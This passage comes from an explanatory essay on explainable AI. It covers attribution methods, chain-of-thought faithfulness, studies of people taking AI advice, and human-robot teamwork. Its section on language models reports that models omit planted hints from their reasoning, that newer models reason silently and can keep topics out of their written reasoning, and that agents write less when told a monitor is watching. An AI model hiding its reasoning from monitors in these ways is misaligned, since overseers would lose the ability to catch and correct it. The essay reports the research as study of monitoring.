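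The strongest and weakest agreement between explanation methods both occurred on images. LIME and a version of SHAP ranked regions of a photograph very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. The single-pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001.

In an online study, about two dozen researchers and engineers saw pairs of conflicting explanations for predictions about defendants and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. They chose the study's version of SHAP in two-thirds of its disagreements with other methods. Its popularity may explain this, but doesn't show that its explanation for a given defendant was right.

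Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods produce explanations that are wrong in different ways. But some disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. In model B from the income example above, the score of 0.6 at £60,000 is above average but falls as income rises, so SHAP gives income a positive value there and the gradient gives it a negative one, and both are correct. The experiments partly support this interpretation. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed closely with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

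Explanation methods can agree and still be wrong, because methods that share an assumption can share its errors. A decision maker can also produce post-hoc explanations that hide a model's bias, which Krishna and colleagues call "fair washing", so an auditor shouldn't rely only on explanations the decision maker supplies.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences, either before its answer, in a *chain of thought*, or after it. These explanations have no scores to delete or compare, but researchers can still test them by introducing a known influence on the answer and checking whether the model mentions it.

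Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues used an early form of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. On 13 sets of hard questions, this and similar hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The models wrote long justifications for their wrong answers, but of the 426 explanations the researchers read that supported the hinted answer, only one mentioned the hint.

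Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on *reasoning models*, which learn to write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, or the answer hidden in data attached to the question. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time, so in most of these cases the written reasoning left out something that had affected the answer. Both rates are far higher than the one in 426 found in the earlier test, although the hints and scoring differed, and both models are now old.

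This test detects only the failure to mention a planted hint that changed the model's answer. A model that mentions the hint may still leave out other influences, and the hint may make a model more confident without changing its answer. A model that doesn't mention the hint also isn't necessarily trying to hide it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, instead traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Presumably it had learned to describe addition from people's descriptions and had learned to add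 separately, with nothing in training to make the two match. The tracing can also misrepresent how the model works, since it relies on a simplified stand-in, but the researchers checked parts of their account by changing features in the model itself.

Since then, models have become able to do much more without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, studies *monitorability*, the extent to which a monitor can catch a system doing something undesirable. Even an incomplete chain of thought can help with this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues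 (2026).

The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in AISI's tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had previously tested could do this only for problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, so their written reasoning depends partly on who they expect to read it.

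Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how OpenAI's methods of building models affect how well their reasoning can be monitored. They measured how well models reason without a written chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Models that predicted text better after their initial training were also better at reasoning silently, and some architecture changes also improved silent reasoning. Later reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and training on text written by other models could both make models better at controlling their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both measurements imperfect proxies, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

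This is less reassuring than OpenAI's March 2026 report that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought and got worse at it with more training after the initial stage. Both results can be true, since the later one is about what some kinds of training can do, but the earlier one no longer supports much confidence about future models.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

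The best argument for reading a chain of thought is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without one. Suppose a bank asks a language model to work out an applicant's average monthly income from three years of statements, leaving out transfers between her own accounts. If the model can't do this without writing out its steps, it has to write down the payments it counted and the subtotals, then use that text to reach the answer. A reader who finds that it counted a transfer as salary has found a real cause of the error. A tester can check whether the model relies on the text by changing a subtotal and seeing whether the answer changes.

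A model can copy an answer from a planted hint without working through the problem. Its written reasoning may therefore still be informative on hard tasks, even though models rarely mentioned using hints. The low rates show, however, that a model can write pages of necessary calculation and still leave out an influence that it needed no calculation to use.

Tests of monitoring give some support to this argument. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that, in practical settings, monitors that read the chain of thought did better than those that saw only the model's actions, and that longer chains were typically more informative. It describes leading models as generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour would require long reasoning. How well the text reflects the computation also depends on training. Xiong, Chen and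 Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested earlier reports that this improves by itself early in reinforcement learning, and found that the improvement depends strongly on the training data, especially its diversity.

The jump from 6 minutes to 40 suggests that fewer tasks now require a language model to write out its reasoning, and many decisions about people never did. A model can check three conditions on a loan application without writing anything. If a lender let a model decide, the reasons it wrote for each refusal could be true, but the task wouldn't require them to be. The lender would learn more about why the model refused an application by changing one fact at a time and running the model again.

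## Experiments on people who receive AI advice

Even a faithful explanation is of little use to an operator unless it helps her make better decisions. To test this, researchers give people cases with known answers, such as loan applications from customers who have since repaid or defaulted. They randomly assign each participant to decide alone, with a system's advice, or with the same advice and an explanation.

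Suppose loan officers get an average of 70 of 100 cases right without help, 78 with the system's advice, and 79 with advice and explanations. Advice with explanations adds nine correct cases, but eight of those come from the advice alone. If the system would get 80 right by itself, the lender would do one case better without the officers. So the same experiment can show that explanations help a lot, a little or not enough, depending on the comparison.

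### An experiment with evenly matched partners

By 2020, several groups had reported that people judge more accurately when they receive AI advice with an explanation than when they work alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed these experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and noticed that in almost all of them, the AI alone would have been more accurate than the people it advised.

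| Task | People alone | System alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Guessing a person's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the fat content of food | 46% | 75% | 74% |

When the system is this much better than the people, anything that makes them copy it more will raise their accuracy, whether or not it helps them notice its mistakes. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where the system was about as accurate as people. In two of their tasks, participants decided whether a review of a beer or a book was positive or negative, and the system was right on 84% of the 50 reviews. In the third, they answered 20 questions from the American law-school admission test, and the system was right on 65%.

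The experiment recruited 1,626 online workers, of whom about 100 ended up in each group. For the reviews, the workers earned five cents for every correct decision and a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they couldn't do just by copying the system. They found out after every case whether they had been right. One group saw the advice with a confidence score, the system's estimate of how likely it was to be correct. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was a set of words highlighted by either LIME or one of the researchers. For the law questions, it was a short written argument.

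In all three tasks, people with the system's advice did better than either people or the system alone. This result, called complementary performance, had not appeared in the earlier experiments. On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right, and people with advice and a confidence score got 89%. Adding explanations did not measurably improve performance. People got 88% of the beer reviews right with LIME's highlighting, and did no better when the researcher chose the words to highlight.

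For the beer reviews and the law questions, an explanation of the system's answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out in the average. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy from 93% to 95% on the 42 reviews that the system gets right, and lowers it from 60% to 50% on the 8 that it gets wrong. On average, they get 0.84 more reviews right in the first group and 0.8 fewer in the second, so their overall score stays at about 88%.

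For the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% on the cases that the system got wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants who saw the system make obvious mistakes learned to rely on it less.

They also tried an *adaptive* explanation, which also gave reasons for the other answer whenever the system's confidence was below its median. In both review tasks, 7 of the system's 8 mistakes fell in this low-confidence half. People disagreed with the system more often there, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. An operator who doubts the advice still has to work out the right answer herself. The confidence score may have been so hard to beat because anyone who looked harder at the low-confidence cases was already looking at nearly all the mistakes.

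### What the pooled experiments show

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues made an early attempt to pool such experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), but had only nine articles. Haag had 27 in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), all on tasks where people sort cases into categories. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone asked more broadly whether people and an AI system together do better than the better of the two alone. They used 106 experiments, many of them without explanations. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers asked this question about generative AI, which includes language models, using 420 papers.

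| Analysis | Comparison | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained advice against advice alone | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Haag | Explained advice against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Haag | Explained advice against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Haag, studies least at risk of bias | Explained advice against advice alone | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
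| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | People with AI against people alone | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | People with AI against the better of the two | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

Most of the 0.52 is the benefit of advice, so a vendor who quoted it as the benefit of explanations would be overstating their effect. Explanations add 0.09. In the beer task, where individual scores had a standard deviation of five or six percentage points, an effect of that size would be about half a percentage point, or one more correct decision in 200.

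Even that may be too high. Haag graded each study for risk of bias, for instance from unclear random assignment or from excluding participants afterwards. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar past cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

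These averages combine different kinds of advice and explanation. Haag counted advice with a confidence score as advice alone, while Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as a kind of explanation. Results also differed a lot between experiments. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the effect in a new experiment could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. An average near zero is therefore a good reason to expect little from adding an explanation to a system, but some explanations may still help with some tasks.

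The negative figures in the table mean that, on average, a decision maker interested only in accuracy would have done better to use the person or the system alone, whichever was better. In the 2024 analysis, the two together outperformed either alone when people were better than the system (0.46), but did worse than the system alone when the system was better (−0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface and a system with the same accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. People alone identified birds correctly 81% of the time, and with the system they reached 90%, more than either achieved alone. They spotted fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time, and with the system they reached 69%, less than the system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust somebody else's answer. If that is right,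 improving the systems will make it harder for people and systems together to outperform both alone, because the system will more often be better at the task than the person.

Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with AI explanations showed larger gains over people alone. This is weaker evidence than Haag's because it compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better models or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they call the result exploratory. AI agents also searched for studies and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers made only small checks.

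### Why trust can rise while accuracy hardly moves

Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust. Their abstract calls this moderate, but it is weak on the scale they use in the paper. Differences in explainability are associated with only about 4% of the variation in trust. Explanations may therefore increase trust only slightly, and any increase can leave accuracy unchanged, because an operator who trusts a system more also accepts more of its bad advice.

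People may also like an explanation that doesn't help them. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, 63% of participants who answered law questions with adaptive explanations found the system's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only a confidence score. The two groups were about equally accurate.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tried to trace how explanations could mislead people. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, first alone and then with a model's advice. Half the participants also saw SHAP scores. The model was 98% accurate, but the researchers tampered with some of its inputs so that its advice was right only half the time. Over the 12 cars, participants on average abandoned a right answer for wrong advice about once and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times.

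Participants who found the system more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result. People with either attitude tended to follow wrong advice more often. Among people with equal trust who held the system equally responsible, those who found it more transparent followed wrong advice less often, but this did not offset the other two effects. People are known to be more careful when they feel responsible for a decision, so an explanation could plausibly make someone careless by making the system seem like a colleague who has done the thinking.

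The experiment only partly supports this story. Participants were randomly assigned to see explanations or not, and the two groups didn't clearly differ in how often they followed wrong advice. The correlation was 0.105, which could easily be chance with 200 people. The rest of the evidence consists of correlations between attitudes and behaviour. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the 12 cases, so some may have reported trusting the system because they had followed its advice.

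A simpler reason is that people often don't read the explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked participants to predict which university students would drop out. To check whether people were paying attention, they hid an instruction to choose the wrong option inside one explanation. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. In 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the system's advice and explanation.

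Participants had little reason to read on in the case with the hidden instruction, because the system agreed with every participant's own first answer. Across all the cases, people took a little over half as long to reach a final answer when the system agreed with them as when it didn't. That is a sensible way to save time, but it means an explanation gets the least attention when the operator and the system have made the same mistake.

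### Wrong advice for clinicians

Most participants in these experiments are online workers with little at stake. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI advice came from a reasonably good model and some from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia too readily in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that supposedly mattered.

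| Advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| From the good model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| From a biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured from the clinicians' accuracy without advice, which was 73%. Biased advice lowered accuracy far more than good advice raised it, and the heat maps didn't reliably protect clinicians from the biased advice. Accuracy with biased advice was about two points higher when heat maps were shown, but this difference could be due to chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The result is compatible with a modest benefit, but not with clinicians generally recognising a biased model once they can see what it relied on.

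Heat maps are also poor at revealing this kind of bias. A heat map can show that a model relied on an odd part of the image, but not that the model gives everyone over 80 the same diagnosis. A hospital would have to compare the model's results for patients of different ages to find that.

A well-written argument for a wrong answer can also do harm. For the law questions, one of Bansal's team wrote a persuasive argument for each option in the style of the exam book's explanations. Participants who read an argument for the system's wrong answer did worse than those who saw only its confidence score. Language models can write arguments of this quality for any answer, so this result matters more now than it did in 2020.

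### Making people think first, and making answers cheaper to check

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ordinary explained advice with three cognitive forcing designs. One asked people for their own answer first, one made them wait for the advice, and one made them ask for it. According to Spillner and colleagues, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

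Relying less on a system doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. Spillner and colleagues had participants answer before seeing the AI's advice, and accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% once they saw it. The system was right in 11 of 15 cases, or 73%, so people did no better than they would have by copying it. Deciding first also gives people an answer to defend, so they may reject good advice along with the bad.

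In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues think that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they would gain from checking it. They ran five experiments in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. On hard mazes, people who saw an explanation followed wrong advice less often than those who saw only the answer. Explanations made no such difference on easy mazes, which people could solve themselves with little effort. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less, and people checked more carefully when they stood to earn more.

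This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify an answer. It also means that over-reliance isn't a fixed human weakness. The participants who skipped Spillner's explanations and those who checked a path through a hard maze may all have been weighing the effort of checking against its benefit, with different amounts of effort involved. But a path through a maze is unusually easy to check. Paying loan officers more for correct decisions, for example, wouldn't help them verify that an applicant will repay.

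### Learning from outcomes

People who never find out whether they were right have little chance to learn when to trust a system. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and recorded what opportunities participants had to learn. Participants typically completed a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on outcomes. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a group that received feedback.

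Berger and colleagues then compared people working with AI against either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. When people got explanations but no feedback, the effect was −0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.48 to −0.11. When they got both, it was +0.3, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative. The second estimate came from only 24 results, compared with 148 for the first. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

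An officer who sees that the system was wrong about three applicants in a row, and that it gave a short job as the main reason each time, can learn to doubt that reason. She needs the outcomes to have any cause for doubt, and the explanations may help her notice what the three cases had in common.

But the comparison is only correlational. None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks or AI systems no better than the participants. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants got feedback after every case and reached complementary performance with explanations, which fits the pattern. They also reached it with a confidence score alone, so the explanations weren't the cause.

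Feedback is also hard to provide for many real decisions. A loan officer has to wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and she never finds out whether the applicants she refused would have repaid. If she wrongly follows the system's advice to refuse someone, she won't learn of the mistake. Some lenders could instead train officers on old cases with known outcomes, though these would include only people who got a loan.

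### Expert players and language models

Language models can explain an answer in words and cite evidence for it, which a bar chart of scores can't do. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI agents built on language models. For some questions, the players first agreed on an answer of their own. They then saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and decided what to submit.

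Players and agents did better together than either did alone. The tournament favoured this result, because the question writers tried to write questions on which people and AI would make up for each other's weaknesses. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since surpassed these, and players might have had less to contribute alongside a stronger agent.

The players' main error was relying too little on suggestions. By the researchers' count, they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to take up a correct suggestion, while wrong suggestions misled them 1.7% of the time. They did worst when one agent repeated their own wrong answer and the other had the right one, failing to switch 64.5% of the time. A matching second opinion is weak evidence if both sides tend to make the same mistakes, but the players evidently found it persuasive.

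Confidence scores were much less useful here than in Bansal's experiment. When the players and an agent disagreed, choosing an answer by the agent's stated confidence was hardly better than chance, so explanations had more room to help. Players abandoned a wrong answer 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Experts can check a cited clue against what they know, so the explanations again seem to have helped by letting players verify the answer. However, the explanations weren't randomly assigned, and agents that cited clues may have been better in other ways. Players also gave weight to features that didn't indicate a correct answer, such as the presence of quotations.

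The share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. Practice with the agents probably contributed, as Berger and colleagues would expect. Only the stronger teams reached the knockout rounds at the end of the tournaments, which may also explain part of the fall.

### Whether participants could have found the right answer

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that conclusions about people's bias in taking advice are too pessimistic. According to Berger and colleagues, their argument is that many experiments don't give participants the information they would need to identify the correct response, so even a perfectly rational decision maker couldn't identify it.

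Fok and Weld's objection to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right supports the same conclusion. If nothing on the screen separates the system's mistakes from its good advice, and the officer is less accurate than the system on every kind of case, her best strategy is to accept all of its advice. A researcher will still count each mistake she accepts as over-reliance. The explanation shouldn't be faulted for failing to reduce that count, because it could not have helped her identify the mistakes.

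The criticism applies well to the used-car experiment. The participants had no special knowledge of car prices and never learned how they were doing, so they had little chance to discover that the advice was right only half the time. It applies much less to Bansal's experiment. The researchers chose reviews with a clear right answer, most people could judge most of them without help, and everyone got feedback. Participants had room to improve on 89%, but explanations didn't help them do so.

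Hullman's research group, the Epistemic Decisions Lab (2026), has proposed a version of SHAP that addresses this problem by highlighting information that the person isn't already using. A loan officer who always checks for past defaults would learn little from seeing that they have a high score, but might benefit from being shown something she tends to overlook. This is a more promising aim than describing the model in full, though it requires a record of how the officer decides on her own.

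Before buying explanation software, a lender could use such records from old cases to estimate the benchmark Guo and colleagues propose, which is the score a rational decision maker would get with the same information. If this benchmark is hardly higher than the system's own score, the loan officers need information from outside the file, such as from a conversation with the applicant, more than they need an explanation.

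## Experiments on working alongside autonomous systems

An autonomous system keeps acting while the person working alongside it thinks, so she can't take her time over a decision. This differs from giving advice to a loan officer, where nothing happens until the officer decides. The person's and the system's actions also change what the other should do next, so they can duplicate each other's work even if each makes sensible decisions alone.

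People and autonomous systems that work together also have to predict each other. Paleja (2023), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Human-Robot Collaboration*, gives the example of a car that learns to overtake from human drivers, some of whom pass on the left and others on the right. If its software fits the average of their behavior, the car will drive straight into the vehicle ahead. A person who shares the road or the controls with such a car also needs to know which side it will pass on.

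### What a partner needs to know

Members of a team have a *shared mental model* if they have the same expectations about who will do what, how they will coordinate and what the outcome will be. Teams that train together can build one gradually. In *ad hoc teaming*, the partners have never worked together, so the person has to learn during the task how the system behaves, often by watching it when she should be doing her own part.

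A mental model is lasting knowledge of how a system behaves, while situation awareness is knowledge of what is happening now. An explanation could help with all three levels of situation awareness. Suppose a loan officer shares a stack of applications with a software agent. The agent checks documents and applies the lender's rule, under which meeting any two of the three conditions is enough.

| Level | What the officer could learn about one application |
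|---|---|
| Perceiving | The agent is checking the applicant's income |
| Understanding | It has found no past default, so a sufficient income would settle the case |
| Foreseeing | If the income is sufficient, it will approve the loan without checking how long she has had her job |

An officer who knows only that the agent is checking the applicant's income might phone her employer for her start date, which the agent may never need.

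The National Academies report distinguishes showing what a system is doing from explaining why. *Display transparency* helps the operator understand the system's actions in real time, and can also cover its plans and how certain it is. *Explainability* provides the reasoning behind what the system did, usually afterwards. In the committee's opinion, people who must act fast will rely mainly on the display, and explanations will mainly improve the mental model they bring to the next task. The two overlap, since an operator can't foresee the system's next step without knowing something about the rule it follows.

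The evidence that transparent displays help people work with autonomous systems is fairly encouraging. The National Academies report cites a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which people could use or reject an intelligent agent's suggestions. Adding the agent's reasoning to the basic display raised correct use by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding its uncertainty as well raised correct use by only another 2%, but correct rejection by another 14%, so showing uncertainty mainly helped people catch bad suggestions. The report also cites a review of 15 studies, which found that transparency reduces the problems that arise when people lose track of what an automated system is doing. But the displays in these studies showed such different things that the committee couldn't say which information is most valuable.

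### DARPA's explainable AI programme

The American military's research agency, DARPA, ran the largest programme to make autonomous systems explainable. It planned the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe two military problems behind it. Intelligence analysts were receiving recommendations from algorithms that often raised false alarms. The Department of Defense also wanted semi-autonomous systems to support its forces, and operators would need to understand how the systems behave to decide when to use them.

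Gunning's slides for prospective bidders list six questions that a user might ask: why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when the user can trust it, and how the user can correct an error. Only the first two are about a single decision. A feature attribution or a counterfactual can help answer those, but the user learns little from either about when the system fails.

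The research teams covered two military problems, data analysis and autonomy. In the first, a system picked out events, such as two trucks being loaded, in large collections of images and video and explained its choices. In the second, a system learned to carry out simulated missions and explained its behaviour in a review afterwards. One team, led by the Palo Alto Research Center, designed a map that divided a simulated aircraft's flight path into segments and explained each one. The team also planned tools for examining what the aircraft could do and predicting how it would perform on a mission.

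DARPA wanted to measure whether users were satisfied with an explanation, whether it improved their mental model, whether they did the task better, and whether they knew when to trust the system. Correcting the system's errors counted as "extra credit". Gunning and Aha set out four conditions for the experiments: the new system with full explanations, with partial ones and with none, and an ordinary state-of-the-art system that couldn't explain itself. The ordinary system is an important comparison because a model built to be explainable might make worse decisions. People could then do better with its explanations than without them, but still do worse than they would with a black box.

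*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reviews the successes and failures of the programme, whose user studies involved about 12,700 people in total. DARPA had asked a team of psychologists for a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work. This proved too ambitious, and the team produced descriptive models instead. The programme also dropped its plan to test every team on common problems, because a wider range of problems seemed more valuable, so it is hard to say which team's method was best. The managers concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every user.

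Some explanation techniques improved performance, although the programme had assumed that more explainable models would perform worse. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the programme's last manager, describes a technique that compares the evidence behind an image classifier's decision with the evidence it used in training. The technique raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

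Turek also lists lessons from the user studies. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for the help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Turek also reports that explanations help more when the system is wrong, but Bansal found that they made people less accurate on the system's mistakes in two of three tasks. Since the slides give no effect sizes, the pooled experiments on advice are better evidence about accuracy. The lessons also don't separate analysts from operators.

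### Building a house with a robot

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested explanations while people and machines worked together. In the video game Minecraft, a person and a computer-controlled robot had to build a four-level house from 89 pieces as quickly as possible. The robot could gather wood and stone, make tools and leave spare materials in a shared chest, but only the person could build. The two couldn't talk, though the person could always see the game from the robot's viewpoint.

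Two small decision trees controlled the robot. One inferred from the person's behaviour what she was doing, such as building or chopping wood, and the other used this to choose the robot's next action. The researchers had written both trees by hand, so they could show people exactly how the robot made its decisions. They compared three conditions: no explanation, a status line that briefly named the robot's current action, and the full decision tree with the active branch highlighted.

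In the first study, 48 people watched the game without playing it. Each saw about ten minutes of play in each condition, and the researchers interrupted every two minutes with multiple-choice questions. To test perception, they might ask how much wood was in the chest. To test understanding, they might ask whether the robot took the player's actions into account. To test foresight, they might ask what the player should do to make the robot chop wood.

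| Level | Status line, compared with no explanation | Decision tree, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Understanding | Better | Better, and also better than the status line |
| Foreseeing | No clear difference | Better |

People could perceive the situation just as well without an explanation, presumably because they could already see both players' screens. The gain in understanding is less impressive than it looks because several of the questions were about which facts the robot used in its decisions, and the tree displays those facts. A viewer could answer them from memory without being able to use the information in a game.

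The second study tested whether people could use the explanations. Its 30 participants had all played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Each built the house alone, then three times with the robot, once in each condition and in random order. For 15 of them, the explanations covered only how the robot chose its actions, while for the other 15 they also covered how it inferred what the participant was doing. The times people took to build the house alone fell into two clusters, and the researchers called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

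Novices finished the house faster with the status line than with no explanation. The decision tree didn't speed them up, and they were slower with it than with the status line. Experts were slower with explanations than without them. They were also slower when they saw both of the robot's trees than when they saw only the one that chose its actions. Paleja and colleagues plot adjusted times and report that these differences are statistically significant, but they don't give the building times in minutes, so the novices may have saved several minutes or only a few seconds.

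The researchers suggest that experts could already predict a robot designed to be helpful, so the explanations only distracted them. The experts did worse when given more information, which fits this idea. But players' ratings of their workload didn't clearly differ between conditions, which is some evidence against it. The groups were also small, the researchers divided them only after looking at the solo times, and even the "novices" knew the game well. The opposite effects on the two groups are a reason to test explanations on the people who will use them, but a study of 30 student-aged players can't show how pilots or warehouse workers would respond.

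The two studies show that better situation awareness doesn't guarantee better teamwork. The decision tree gave viewers the most understanding and foresight, but it didn't make either group of players faster than they were with no explanation. Players still rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when it came with the tree. The researchers had told them they would play with three different robots, but it was the same one each time.

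### Changing how the system behaves

A person who understands why a robot keeps fetching the wrong wood may still be unable to stop it. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024), a later study from the same group, let people edit their software teammate's decision tree over repeated games. Paleja and colleagues found that teams developed more when people could edit the tree than when they could only read it. Turek reports a similar result from DARPA's programme, where letting users advise a self-driving car through written rules raised their trust well beyond what explanations alone achieved.

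But the teammates that used decision trees did worse than those that used black-box models, which were easier to train. Both kinds did worse than a simple hand-designed cooperation strategy. Rudin's argument that interpretable models lose little accuracy therefore doesn't hold for this task, at least with the training methods the researchers had.

The problem may be cooperation, since interpretable models have controlled vehicles well. In simulated driving, Paleja's decision trees matched or outperformed neural networks, and in one difficult scenario they did 33% better with several hundred times fewer parameters. People also predicted what a driving model would do faster and more accurately with a tree, or the same tree written as a paragraph, than with a neural network. That study tested prediction on paper, and a driver would have much less time to trace a branch.

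### When an explanation is worth the attention

The house-building results make sense if reading an explanation takes time. Suppose the robot takes 60 actions during a game, and the player loses 40 seconds whenever she misunderstands one. Without an explanation, a novice misunderstands one action in ten and an expert one in fifty. A status line takes one second to read and a decision tree takes five, and either prevents the misunderstanding.

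| Player and explanation | Average time saved per action | Reading time per action | Effect over 60 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, status line | 4 seconds | 1 second | 3 minutes saved |
| Novice, decision tree | 4 seconds | 5 seconds | 1 minute lost |
| Expert, status line | 0.8 seconds | 1 second | 12 seconds lost |
| Expert, decision tree | 0.8 seconds | 5 seconds | About 4 minutes lost |

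These figures are invented, but they produce the same pattern as the experiment without assuming that anyone misread the tree. They also suggest that showing the tree for fewer actions would be a better design. If the novice saw it for only ten actions, including the six she would have misunderstood, she would save 240 seconds and spend 50 reading. The tree would then be slightly better than a constant status line. But the system would have to predict which of its actions would surprise her.

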